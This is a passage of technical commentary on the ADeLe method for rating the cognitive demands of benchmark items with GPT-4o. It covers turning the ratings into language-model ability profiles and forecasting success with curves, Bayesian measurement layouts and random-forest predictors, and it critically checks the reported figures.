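One of the larger errors concerns a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation. The human raters judged that it required no knowledge of applied sciences, presumably because they saw it as biology, a natural science. GPT-4o rated its demand for applied-science knowledge at 4. A predictor using that rating would treat a correct answer as evidence of advanced knowledge of medicine or engineering.

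The human raters made mistakes too. Zhou and colleagues mention misread terms, questions beyond the raters' expertise, cultural differences, and ratings that people could not explain afterwards, possibly because they were tired. The consensus removes some of these errors, which may be why GPT-4o agrees with it slightly better than the raters agreed with one another. This higher agreement does not show that GPT-4o is the better rater. The raters belonged to the team that developed the rubrics, and people who had only the written rubrics might agree less.

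Zhou and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o's ratings are stable by shuffling the answer options in 200 multiple-choice questions and having it rate the questions again. The index between the old and new ratings averaged 0.916. They describe this as near perfect, but by the same formula it is equivalent to a one-level change in about half of the ratings. Across dimensions, the index ranged from 0.74 for everyday knowledge to 0.97 for volume.

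Shuffling the options should not affect what a question demands, so all of these changes in the ratings are errors. They matter most when a demand is close to the model's ability. For a model with an ability of 4.5, changing an item's rating from 4 to 5 turns a predicted pass into a predicted failure. The test also covers only shuffling, and rewording the questions or the rubrics might well shift the ratings more.

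### Choosing a rater

Two other language models rated the same items with the same rubrics: DeepSeek-V3, a large model, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small one that runs on a single graphics card. Zhou and colleagues trained predictors on each set of ratings and tested them on whole held-out benchmarks. The AUROCs are averages over the 15 subject models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Rater | Agreement with the human consensus | AUROC on new benchmarks |
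|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.747 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.714 |

The 0.74 for Llama seems to be a mistake, since the 18 values behind it average 0.77. Either way, a far smaller model agreed noticeably less with the human raters, but using its ratings lowered the AUROC by only 0.033. Some of the rating errors probably average out when a predictor learns from thousands of items. Unguessability, one of the more useful inputs, is also the same whoever does the rating.

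Llama's ratings were less predictive than DeepSeek-V3's on held-out tasks, with an AUROC of 0.764 against 0.809. Llama was weakest at rating knowledge of formal sciences, where its agreement with the consensus was 0.54, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4o. A rater that can't follow a piece of mathematics will struggle to judge how advanced it is. GPT-4o may have the same problem with items written to challenge much stronger models.

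The average can hide such weaknesses. DeepSeek-V3 was better than GPT-4o on applied sciences (0.88 against 0.75) but worse on formal sciences (0.67 against 0.81). Someone forecasting results on medical questions might therefore prefer DeepSeek-V3, but these differences are uncertain because each dimension had only 50 items.

It makes sense to use the same exact version of a rater throughout, as Zhou and colleagues did with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. If a newer version rates the same items half a level lower, abilities measured with the two versions are no longer comparable, and the safe remedy is to rate the whole collection again. An open-weight model makes it easier to keep the version fixed because its developer cannot withdraw it.

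The number of items to check by hand depends on the purpose of the check. With 50 items and errors of the size reported, the standard error of the rater's average bias is about 0.13 levels, which is small enough to detect that a rater is half a level too generous overall. But three items at a given level are too few to estimate the rater's bias at that level with useful precision, and the top levels matter most for strong models. Checking 30 items at each of the six levels would take one person two to four hours per rubric.

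### Gaps in the item set

To build the collection, Zhou and colleagues searched the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences and some other venues for public benchmarks with objective answers that software could grade. They excluded multiple-choice questions with fewer than four options and benchmarks on which models of GPT-4's standard scored 75% or more. Nine sources met the criteria. From these, they took at most 500 items per task, for a total of 21,996.

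They then removed about a quarter of these items. They dropped most of them because GPT-4o judged the item to be subjective, ambiguous or wrong in its answer key, or because two AI graders disagreed about whether GPT-4o's answer was correct. A few more had no usable ratings. In a sample of 100 graded answers from the remaining items, 98 grades were right.

The collection is less varied than its 20 benchmarks suggest. According to counts on the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's website, about a third of the items come from MMLU-Pro and another fifth from TimeBench, a set of questions about dates and the order of events. Few items demand much verbal expression, because software had to be able to grade the answers, which ruled out long pieces of writing. Most benchmarks require no social cognition or spatial reasoning. Only around 300 items contribute to the estimates of social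 ability, which Zhou and colleagues advise interpreting with caution.

Some demands are also strongly correlated. Across the collection, the scale for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction has two correlations above 0.8, and is closely related to logical reasoning and to the metacognitive demands, such as critical thinking. Zhou and colleagues argue that two dimensions are still distinct if someone could write an item that is high on one and low on the other, and that a correlation of 0.8 allows for such items. That is a fair defence of the concepts, but if nearly every item demands both abstraction and logic, we can't tell from a model's failures which one it lacks.

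This overlap harms forecasts much less. Zhou and colleagues report that a predictor using only six of the 19 dimensions, chosen for their importance in earlier predictions, had an AUROC of 0.735 on new benchmarks, close to the result with all 19. So good forecasts are not evidence that each of the 18 demands measures something separate. To test that, researchers would need items written for the purpose, such as long but simple logic exercises, or social puzzles that require no general knowledge.

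Zhou and colleagues say the collection has very few good items at level 5 or above, although knowledge of natural sciences has more than most dimensions. The strongest models they tested passed many level-5 items, so the data cannot show the limits of those models' abilities. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that no item is rated above 5 and that this weakens the estimates for the most capable models.

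A rating of 5+ also lumps together everything from a hard graduate question to an open research problem. Zhou and colleagues propose keeping the current rubrics and adding a second set to divide the 5+ items into levels from 5 to 10+. Existing ratings below 5 would stay valid. However, the human definition cannot extend to level 10, which refers to a group of ten billion people, more than the world's population.

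### GPT-4o as both rater and subject

GPT-4o rated the items and was also one of the 15 models tested. If it mistakes a subtle question for a simple one, it may give the question a low rating and then fail it, which would make its results look less predictable than they are. It may also give high ratings to whatever it finds difficult. The ratings would then partly describe GPT-4o's own weaknesses, and its results would look more predictable. On randomly held-out items, it was the most predictable of the 15.

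Zhou and colleagues reply that GPT-4o's rating errors have little or no relationship to its failures. For each dimension, they measured the correlation between GPT-4o's disagreement with the human consensus on an item and its failure on that item. The correlations average −0.06, but they range from −0.35 to 0.38, and the positive and negative values cancel out in the average. With 50 items per dimension, chance would put about one of the 18 correlations beyond ±0.28, but five are. This suggests that rating errors and failures are related in some dimensions, though not in a consistent direction.

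They also report that the human consensus was never two or more levels above GPT-4o's rating, which would rule out the most worrying error, a large underestimate of an item's demands. But their own charts show two exceptions. Among the 13 everyday-knowledge items that the human raters put at level 3, GPT-4o rated one at 0 and another at 1. The claim may apply only to each item's highest demand, since that is what the accompanying table lists.

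GPT-4o was still the most predictable subject on randomly held-out items when DeepSeek-V3 or Llama-3.1-8B did the rating, so its predictability cannot be mainly due to rating its own test. On new benchmarks, a model's ratings may give slightly better predictions for models from the same developer. Replacing GPT-4o's ratings with DeepSeek-V3's lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.02 for the six OpenAI models and raised it by 0.01 for the four DeepSeek models. But these differences are small, and the largest drop was for Babbage-002, which has little in common with GPT-4o.

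GPT-4o's role in selecting the items may be a bigger problem. It removed items whose answer key it labelled clearly wrong. Zhou and colleagues report that a human judge who checked 50 of the removed items agreed with GPT-4o's label on 32%, disagreed on 6% and could not tell on 62%. If the answer key was right in many of the uncertain cases, GPT-4o removed questions it would probably have failed. That would raise its score and leave the collection with fewer hard items. Using another model's demand ratings would not restore the removed items.

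## Turning demand ratings into an ability profile

An ability profile places a model on the same scales as the items. For each of the 18 rated demands, Zhou and colleagues measure how the model's pass rate falls as the demand rises, then reduce the result to a single number. The calculation needs only the items' ratings and the model's own passes and failures.

### Choosing the items for one dimension

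Grouping items by their level of one demand, such as natural-science knowledge, and computing the pass rate in each group doesn't isolate that ability, because a model may fail an item with easy science that requires difficult reasoning. Items that make only one demand would avoid this problem, but Zhou and colleagues say they are hard to find. Testing every combination of demand levels is also impossible, because 18 demands with six levels each give about 100 trillion combinations, and ADeLe has 16,108 items.

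They settled on a compromise that they call dominant slices. To find the pass rate at level 3 of a dimension, they keep the items rated 3 on that dimension and no higher than 3 on any other. The supplement lists the ratings of three items, all of which have level 2 for identifying relevant information:

| Item | Highest demand | Where the item counts |
|---|---|---|
| A question about population | Identifying relevant information, at 2 | That dimension, at level 2 |
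| A question about Baron Todd | Attention and scan, everyday knowledge and atypicality, all at 3 | All three dimensions, at level 3 |
| A question about a 58-year-old man | Knowledge of applied sciences, at 5 | That dimension, at level 5 |

Only the population question helps measure how well a model identifies relevant information. The Baron Todd question's highest demand is tied across three dimensions, so it counts toward all three, and one failure lowers the pass rate on each. The project website of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gives a stricter rule, under which a question counts toward a dimension only if all its other demands are lower, so the Baron Todd question would not count toward any dimension.

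No item in the collection is rated 0 on every dimension, so there is no slice for level 0, and so each dimension has at most five pass rates, for levels 1 to 5.

### Fitting the curve

The next step is to fit a falling logistic curve to the five pass rates:

$$P(l)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,s(l-m)}}.$$

Here *l* is the demand level, *m* is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, and *s* is the curve's steepness. Psychometricians call this a person characteristic curve, and Zhou and colleagues rename it the subject characteristic curve. It shows how one subject's chance of passing falls as the item's demands rise, whereas an item's curve in IRT shows how the chance of passing that item rises with the subject's ability.

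Every level with at least 100 items has the same weight in the fit, and levels with fewer items have proportionally less. Zhou and colleagues also add an artificial data point, the anchor, with a pass rate of zero at level 20 and as much weight as all the real levels combined. They consider a pass rate of zero plausible there because, by their definition of the levels, it would take a group of 10<sup>20</sup> people to find one who could answer a level-20 item.

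The ability is the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, which works out as

$$\text{ability}=\frac{1}{s}\ln\left(1+e^{sm}\right).$$

If the curve starts close to 100%, the area is almost the same as the halfway point *m*. With *m* = 4 and *s* = 1, the area is 4.02. The two differ more when the curve is flat or the model is weak. With *m* = 4 and *s* = 0.3, the area is 4.88. A very weak model with *m* = −1 and *s* = 0.5 has a pass rate below 50% even at level 0, but its area is still 0.95.

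Zhou and colleagues prefer the area because it can't be negative and other researchers could compute it without assuming a logistic curve. The project website instead defines ability as the halfway point. Anyone comparing scores from different sources should check which definition each source uses, especially for weak models.

### What an ability of 4 means

An ability of 4 is easy to misread as meaning that the model can do level-4 tasks. It means that the model passes about half of the level-4 items in the slice. How it does at other levels depends on the steepness of the curve, as these examples with a halfway point of 4 show:

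| Steepness *s* | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Highest level with a 90% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 73% | 62% | 50% | 38% | none |
| 1 | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2.9 |

Someone who needs 90% reliability could give the third model tasks of almost level 3 but could not give the first model any tasks. The usual profile chart shows only the abilities, so these three models would look nearly identical on it. Zhou and colleagues report that some real curves are moderately steep and others flatter.

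Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, so it should pass slightly more than half of the level-4 items and fewer than half of the level-5 items. If *s* were 1, the curve would give 57% and 33%. These predictions don't apply to an item that requires level-4 science and level-5 reasoning, because the slice excludes such items.

### Does the ability depend on other models or on the mix of items?

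In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues describe a profile as "completely independent of other LLMs". This is true of the estimation, which doesn't use any other model's results. Adding a stronger model to the study therefore leaves existing profiles unchanged, whereas in IRT it can shift the parameters. But the profiles do depend on GPT-4o, which filtered the items and rated their demands.

It is harder to make the measured ability independent of the mix of items. Because the levels have equal weight, adding many level-5 items to a collection doesn't lower the ability, unless the level has fewer than 100 items, in which case extra items increase its weight. But the pass rate at level 4 depends on what else the level-4 items require.

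Suppose a model passes 80% of level-4 science items that need little mathematics, and 30% of those that also need level-4 quantitative reasoning. Its overall pass rate on level-4 science items is 70% if a fifth of them need that reasoning, and 40% if four-fifths do. The model's knowledge of science hasn't changed, but the first collection would suggest an ability above 4 and the second an ability below 4. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that dominant slices make the results depend on how demands are correlated in the collection, and that calibration may suffer when items are less pure.

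Slicing can also attribute a failure to the wrong ability. Suppose a model is excellent at mathematics but very poor at chemistry, and it fails an item that requires level-4 mathematics and level-3 chemistry because of the chemistry. Since mathematics is the higher demand, the failure lowers the model's score for formal sciences, while the natural-science slice excludes the item. This matters most for models with very uneven abilities, for which a profile would be most useful.

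The curve also has no parameter for guessing, and the slices don't account for unguessability. Replacing ten-option multiple-choice questions with four-option ones would therefore raise a model's measured ability, because the model would guess more answers correctly.

Zhou and colleagues found that ADeLe-Light, a reduced collection of 6,179 items, gives profiles similar to those from the full set, which is some evidence that the profiles are stable. They suggest using it for systems that are expensive to run, or to compare versions of a model during development, but recommend the full set for final results. Because ADeLe-Light and the full set have similar distributions of demands, this is only a weak test of whether profiles depend on the mix of items. A stronger test would estimate one profile from half of the benchmarks and another from the other half, then compare them.

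### Abilities above 5

The ability scale on the published charts goes up to 8, although the highest demand rating is "5 or above". An ability above 5 is found by extending the curve beyond the data, and can depend heavily on the anchor.

Suppose a strong model passes 95%, 94%, 92%, 90% and 86% of the items at levels 1 to 5. Its pass rate never comes close to 50%, so the fit has to guess where it would. These are the approximate results of a least-squares fit with equal weight for each level:

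| Anchor | Ability |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Zero at level 20 | 9 |
| Zero at level 10 | 6.4 |

The model's answers are the same in all three rows. Nobody has observed a pass rate at level 10 or level 20, so the data cannot show which anchor is best. The anchor hardly matters for a model whose pass rate crosses 50% within the rated range. For example, a curve with a halfway point of 4 and a steepness of 1 is already below 1% at level 10. Llama's 4.3 therefore depends much less on the choice of anchor than an 8 would.

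By 2026, researchers had profiles for 21 models, including the original 15. On every dimension, at least one model had an ability above 5, so the best of these models probably pass more than half of the hardest items in the collection. Scores above 5 depend on how reliably the models answer questions below their limits, and a few wrong answer keys could change the scores a lot, so the difference between a 6 and a 7 doesn't measure what models can do at those levels.

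The highest abilities rise in nearly straight lines when plotted against release date, though the trend is least clear for attention and scan. This is weaker evidence of steady progress than it appears, because the most recent points rely on extrapolation. None of the 21 models was a version of Claude, and they answered text questions without tools.

In the same work, the researchers tried to give the scores a human reference point, using 183 questions from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. They defined a hypothetical student who passes every question that at least a certain share of real 13- and 14-year-olds pass and fails all the others, then estimated that student's profile. By mid-2024, the best models had overtaken a hypothetical student in roughly the top fifth wherever a comparison was possible. The comparison is approximate because real students miss some easy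 questions and get some hard ones right.

Comparisons within the rated range are more reliable. In the original study, abilities in the knowledge dimensions depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models such as o1 did especially well on logical and quantitative reasoning, learning and abstraction, and, more surprisingly, social cognition. In the Llama and DeepSeek-R1-Distilled families, moving from the second-largest model to the largest brought smaller gains on nearly every dimension. Zhou and colleagues argue that ability scores show this slowdown more clearly than benchmark averages, which flatten as they approach 100% whether or not the model is still improving.

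### Forecasting from the profile alone

A profile and an item's demand levels are enough to make a forecast, without training a predictor. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for this, which they call an algebraic assessor. It subtracts each demand *d* from the corresponding ability *a* and applies the logistic function σ, which gives a separate chance of success for each dimension. It then combines these with the chance *g* of guessing the answer:

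$$S=\left(\frac{1}{19}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{18}\sigma(a_i-d_i)^r+g^r\right]\right)^{1/r}.$$

The setting *r* determines the type of average. With *r* = 1 it is the ordinary arithmetic mean, and as *r* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which gives more influence to low values. For simplicity, the formula uses a steepness of 1 for every curve.

In an example with two dimensions and no guessing, a model has abilities of 4 and 2, and an item demands 2 and 4. The model's chances of meeting the two demands are σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(−2) = 0.12. Their arithmetic mean is 0.50 and their geometric mean is 0.32. With *r* = 0.25, the forecast is 0.37. Multiplying the chances, as in the noncompensatory IRT model, would give 0.10.

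A weakness on one dimension lowers the geometric mean less as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose a model is three levels above the demand on 17 dimensions and two levels below it on the last. The geometric mean of the 18 chances is 0.85, although the model lacks an ability that the item requires. In the preprint's toy example, failure is predicted because an ability of 2 falls short of a demand of 4, but the geometric mean without the guessing term gives a 52% chance of success.

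The formula also treats guessing oddly. An open-ended question has an unguessability of 100%, so *g* is 0. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so the formula forecasts certain failure on every such item, however easy it is. With *r* = 0.25, a model with unlimited abilities would get a forecast of at most 81% on an open-ended question. The published formula has no correction for this. Software could replace the zero with a small number, but one in a million would cut the forecast roughly in half, while one in a hundred would lower it by about a fifth. It would make more sense to add the chance of guessing only when the model does not know the answer, as the three-parameter IRT model does.

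Despite these flaws, the forecasts rank items fairly well. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| Type of average | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric (*r* = 0) | 0.738 | 0.206 |
| In between (*r* = 0.25) | 0.757 | 0.106 |
| Arithmetic (*r* = 1) | 0.741 | 0.137 |

With *r* = 0.25, the AUROC ranges from 0.614 for Babbage-002 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. The calibration error is 0.106, so these forecasts are more useful for ranking items than as probabilities.

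These figures do not seem to come from held-out items, because Zhou and colleagues list separate results for new items, new tasks and new benchmarks for their trained predictors, but only one set for the formula. They probably estimated the profiles from the same results they used to test the formula. They also picked the best *r* by comparing these scores. This probably raises the scores only slightly, because a profile compresses about 16,000 results into 18 numbers and cannot store the results for individual items. But the 0.757 measures how well a profile summarises known results, not how well the formula would work on a new benchmark.

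It is also not much better than the 0.742 that the trained predictor reached on held-out items with only three ratings, and well below the 0.838 it reached with the full set. The choice of demands does affect the formula's performance somewhat. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their rubrics with ones based on Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals, the formula's best AUROC was 0.700.

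### Measurement layouts

The forecasts above treat each ability as an exact number. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), John Burden and colleagues describe a method that also estimates how uncertain each ability estimate is. It uses a measurement layout, which is a set of equations for how an item's features and a system's abilities combine to produce success or failure. Like ADeLe, the method estimates the abilities of one system at a time.

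They first applied it to 68 entries in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which a program controls an agent that has to reach rewards in a three-dimensional arena. The analysis used 69 simple items. An agent has to see the reward and get to it, so the layout has a chance of success for each:

$$p_{\text{navigation}}=\sigma\left(N-D\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}B\right)+RX\right),\qquad p_{\text{vision}}=\sigma(V-Z).$$

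*N* and *V* are the agent's navigation and visual abilities. *D* is the distance to the reward, and *B* is 0 if the reward starts in front of the agent, 0.5 if to one side and 1 if behind. A reward 2 units behind the agent is therefore as hard to reach as one 3 units ahead. *R* is a tendency to go right, *X* records which side the reward is on, and *Z* increases as the reward gets smaller. The layout multiplies the two chances and then allows for some noise.

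Bayesian inference starts from a prior for each unknown, and here the priors treat every ability within the allowed range as equally plausible. The software then draws a large sample of possible ability profiles, in which profiles that fit the agent's results well appear more often. The spread of the sample shows how uncertain the estimates are. To forecast performance on a new item, the researcher computes the chance of success for each sampled profile and averages the results.

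For example, the agent Juohmaru succeeded on 54% of the items, and its estimated navigation ability was 2.50 with a standard deviation of 1.08. If a reward is 4 units straight ahead, the navigation term is 18% at the central estimate, 7% at one standard deviation below it and 40% at one above. Averaging over the whole range of possible abilities gives about 22%. With so few items, some estimates are too uncertain to support any conclusion. Even the strongest bias in the competition, a rightward bias of 1.14, had a standard deviation of 0.76.

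To test the forecasts, Burden and colleagues held out a random fifth of the items and repeated this 15 times. For agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, the layout had better Brier scores than a constant forecast of the agent's average success rate. They point out that these agents have the most variation to explain. The equations may also have made the layout's forecasts worse for the best agents. *V* cannot exceed 1.9, so the visual term is never above 87%, but several agents succeeded on 99% of the items.

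A second experiment tested whether the method finds the right abilities. Nobody knows the true abilities of real agents, so one team invented 30 agents with known profiles and simulated their results on tests of object permanence, the understanding that objects still exist when out of sight. Another team, which had not seen the profiles, tried to recover them with a layout of seven abilities. The second team's descriptions were correct for about 75% of the agents. It was especially good at identifying agents that had object permanence but failed because of a specific weakness, such as trouble with ramps or lava.

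The numerical estimates were less impressive. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.28 for object permanence and 0.38 for ramps. If the true abilities were spread evenly over the scale, always guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.29. For the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout, the error fell to 0.13 for object permanence but rose from 0.16 to 0.24 for vision.

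The failures came mainly from features missing from the layout. One agent had object permanence only in tasks with cups. The layout did not include the type of task, so the team concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms. The method also failed to identify "fraudsters", agents that passed by using tricks such as going to where they last saw the reward. Even so, the layout consistently predicted success on unseen items better than average success did.

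More data would not necessarily expose such a trick. If a layout has no term for the trick, the inference can only attribute the resulting successes to the abilities the layout includes. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* discusses the same kind of inference for language models. In its framework, a conclusion about an ability depends on the prior probability of different strategies, the demands of the task and other factors that affect performance.

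Zhou and colleagues suggest that a similar approach could turn ADeLe profiles into forecasts. A layout could also replace the dominant slices by using every item to estimate all 18 abilities together. A failure on the item with level-4 mathematics and level-3 chemistry would then count as evidence about both abilities. If two demands almost always occur together, both estimates would have wide margins, which would at least show the reader that the data cannot separate the two abilities. The data would also leave a wide margin on an ability above 5, provided the prior allowed for one.

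The main drawback is that someone has to decide which abilities can compensate for one another and write the equations, which Burden and colleagues say takes detailed knowledge of the domain. Estimating many abilities at once also requires many items. ADeLe has far more items than the Animal-AI experiment, but its tasks range from chemistry to social reasoning, and writing a convincing set of equations for all of them is much harder than writing one for finding a reward in an arena.

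## Training a predictor on demand ratings

Forecasting from an ability profile requires choosing a formula for combining the demands. Zhou and colleagues got better forecasts by letting a learning algorithm work out the combination from past results. They trained a separate assessor for each of the 15 subject models. Each assessor uses an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability as inputs, but not the ability profile.

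### The three predictors

The algorithm is a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. To build a tree, the software finds the yes-or-no question about the ratings that best separates passed items from failed ones, such as whether the logical-reasoning level is 4 or more. It splits the items by their answers and repeats this for each group until the groups are small or contain only passes or only failures. A new item's ratings place it in one of these final groups, and that group's pass rate is the tree's forecast. A single tree tends to fit accidents in the training data, so the software builds each tree from a different random sample of the items and considers only a few randomly chosen ratings at each split.

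A forest can learn that an AI model is likely to fail an item requiring very advanced mathematics, even if the item's other demands are low. The demand levels don't need to be evenly spaced, because splits such as "level 4 or higher" use only their order. But a forest cannot extrapolate to new combinations of demands. If no training item combines advanced chemistry with difficult social reasoning, the forecast for such an item is based on whichever training items the splits group with it.

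For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained two predictors on the text of the questions. One is a random forest that uses GloVe, a 2014 method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. Averaging these lists over a question ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same average. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned (trained further) to output the chance of a pass instead of more text.

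Training and testing the forest on demand ratings took about four seconds per subject model on a laptop processor. The word embeddings took 160 seconds, and fine-tuning Llama took about 300 hours on a data-centre graphics card. The four seconds don't include producing the ratings, which took almost 290,000 calls to GPT-4o. Each new item requires 18 more calls. But the same ratings work for every subject model, whereas the researchers had to fine-tune Llama separately for each one.

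### Results on new items, tasks and benchmarks

The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 subject models, with the expected calibration error (ECE) in brackets. More accurate models have more weight, so OpenAI's o1 counts about eight times as much as Babbage-002.

| Held out | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.838 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
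| Whole tasks | 0.811 (0.024) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 (0.038) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

(The AUROCs for demand ratings are those of the *Nature* version. The preprint has 0.839 and 0.810 in the first two rows. The figures for the other two predictors come from the preprint.)

On random items, the predictor trained on demand ratings was no better at ranking than fine-tuned Llama, which had the higher AUROC for ten of the 15 subjects. This is still a good result, since the 19 ratings were as informative as the full text. The ratings-based predictor did better on less familiar items, outperforming fine-tuned Llama for 13 subjects on new tasks and for all 15 on new benchmarks. Its probabilities were also much more accurate. On new benchmarks, they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for fine-tuned Llama.

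Zhou and colleagues conclude that predictors trained on the ratings are less prone to overfitting, which means learning patterns that hold only in the training data. Text contains many such patterns. For example, if the training benchmarks that mention dates are easy, a predictor might learn that the subject usually passes questions with dates, which may not hold for the next benchmark.

The AUROC of 0.480 for word embeddings is worse than guessing, which would give 0.5. For GPT-4o it was 0.398, so failed items tended to get higher forecasts than passed ones. Holding out whole benchmarks can produce this result by itself. In the earlier example of two ten-item benchmarks, the easy one has a 90% pass rate and the hard one has 10%. A predictor that forecasts the pass rate in its training data would forecast 10% for the easy benchmark, after training only on the hard one, and 90% for the hard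 benchmark, after training only on the easy one. Pooling all 20 forecasts gives an AUROC of 0.10, although the predictor has not learned anything false about individual items.

With 20 benchmarks, the averages would shift much less, but small shifts can still matter because AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. If the published AUROCs pool the held-out benchmarks, this effect may explain some of the collapse and may also have lowered the other two predictors' scores.

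GloVe averages are also a weak baseline. In the coding study by Ge and colleagues, the ratings beat embeddings from a language model by only 0.02 to 0.03 on held-out benchmarks. The 0.055 lead over fine-tuned Llama is therefore a fairer measure of what the ADeLe ratings add than the 0.267 lead over GloVe.

A held-out benchmark in this experiment may also closely resemble benchmarks in the training data. The 20 benchmarks come from nine sources, including six from TimeBench, four from AGIEval (a collection of human examinations) and four from LiveBench. If TimeQA is held out, for example, the predictor can still train on TempReason, another TimeBench set about the timing of events. Holding out all the benchmarks from a source together would be a stricter test.

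### Why o1 became harder to predict

The averages combine subject models with very different results. For GPT-4o, the AUROC of the demand-based forecasts fell from 0.881 on random items to 0.826 on new benchmarks. For o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, it fell from 0.853 to 0.710, only slightly ahead of fine-tuned Llama's 0.704 on the new benchmarks.

Zhou and colleagues give two explanations for the weaker forecasts on new benchmarks. One is that 63 tasks cover only part of the space of possible demands. Some benchmarks, such as the chemistry set ChemLLMBench, have combinations of demands that rarely occur elsewhere, so the forest has almost no similar items to learn from. The other is a lack of very hard items, so the ratings rarely identify an item the best models are likely to fail. The researchers expect more varied and harder items to raise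 forecasts on new benchmarks to the level of the random split.

Both explanations are reasonable, but neither accounts for the difference between reasoning models and the rest. The 15 forests had the same items and the same ratings, so any gaps in coverage were the same for all of them. The lack of hard items could explain o1, which passes 84% of the collection, but not the weaker reasoning models:

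| Subject model | Items passed | AUROC, random items | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B | 70% | 0.828 | 0.691 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 56% | 0.813 | 0.676 |

The forecasts for the 14B and 7B models got much worse on new benchmarks, and the 7B model has the lowest AUROC of all 15 models, even though both fail many items. The 14B model is about as accurate as GPT-4o, and the 7B model fails nearly half the items.

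Randomness partly explains why the reasoning models are harder to predict. The researchers ran them at a temperature of 0.6 or 1 and the others at 0, so the reasoning models' results probably vary more from run to run. But this should make them harder to predict on every split, so it doesn't explain why the gap between GPT-4o and the 14B model grew from 0.05 on random items to 0.135 on new benchmarks. Perhaps what makes an item hard for a reasoning model differs more from one benchmark to the next, or depends on something the rubrics leave out.

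The o1 forecasts were still well calibrated on new benchmarks, with an ECE of 0.015, compared with 0.058 for GPT-4o. The predictor could estimate roughly how often o1 would pass, but was much worse at identifying which items o1 would fail.

### Which ratings matter

Zhou and colleagues measured each rating's importance by shuffling its values among the items and checking how much worse the forecasts became. Across the 15 forests, the most important rating was "calibrating knowns and unknowns", followed by unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, abstraction, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information.

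Many of the ratings rise and fall together, so the top-ranked one may partly reflect general difficulty. Its rank therefore doesn't show that models fail mainly because they don't know the limits of their knowledge. The ranking also depends on the models. Logical reasoning was second in importance for the Llama models but not in the top ten for the DeepSeek models, all of which are reasoning models.

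The researchers also trained predictors on selected ratings and on other rating schemes. The results below are for new benchmarks and come from random forests unless otherwise stated.

| Inputs | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.747 | 0.038 |
| 11 broader ratings, made by merging related ones | 0.745 | 0.042 |
| The six most important ratings | 0.742 | 0.056 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.731 | 0.042 |
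| Miller and Tang's categories plus a difficulty rating | 0.711 | 0.061 |
| All 19 ratings, with logistic regression | 0.710 | 0.059 |
| Bloom's taxonomy plus a difficulty rating | 0.706 | 0.066 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.699 | 0.090 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.644 | 0.089 |
| Bloom's taxonomy only | 0.582 | 0.095 |
| Miller and Tang's categories only | 0.558 | 0.089 |

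(One caption in the supplement attaches the six-rating description to an AUROC of 0.735. That table actually belongs to a single forest trained on all 15 subject models together, and the figure for six ratings is 0.742.)

Six ratings predict success almost as well as all 19. The comparison slightly favors the six, because Zhou and colleagues chose them using forests trained on random splits, which included items from the benchmarks they later held out. When the researchers added ratings one at a time, starting with the most important, forecasts on unfamiliar items stopped improving after about eight. They still advise against dropping the rest, since other benchmarks or models may depend on different demands. That is sensible for a general set of scales, but the current data give little evidence that the less important ratings help.

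On random items, atypicality, volume and unguessability predicted success slightly better than the single difficulty rating, but on new benchmarks their AUROC fell from 0.742 to 0.644, well below the difficulty rating's 0.699. They probably helped the forest identify which benchmark an item came from, because items from one benchmark often have the same number of answer options and take about the same time. The forest could then base its predictions on the subject's earlier results on that benchmark, which don't exist for a new one.

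The researchers used a simple logistic regression that adds up weighted ratings, much like the linear logistic test model, and has no terms for pairs of demands. It did worse than the forest did with the same 19 ratings, so some of the forest's success comes from combining demands in more complicated ways than adding them up. A single forest for all 15 subject models, with the model's name as an extra input, had 15 times as many results to learn from but did no better than separate forests.

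The researchers also tried two taxonomies from other fields, Bloom's learning goals and Miller and Tang's categories of what people use language models for, such as summarising or looking up information. Both performed close to chance when predicting o1's success on new benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.502 and 0.494. The choice of scales therefore matters, but neither taxonomy was meant to predict difficulty, so beating them is weaker evidence for the demand scales than beating the single difficulty rating would be.

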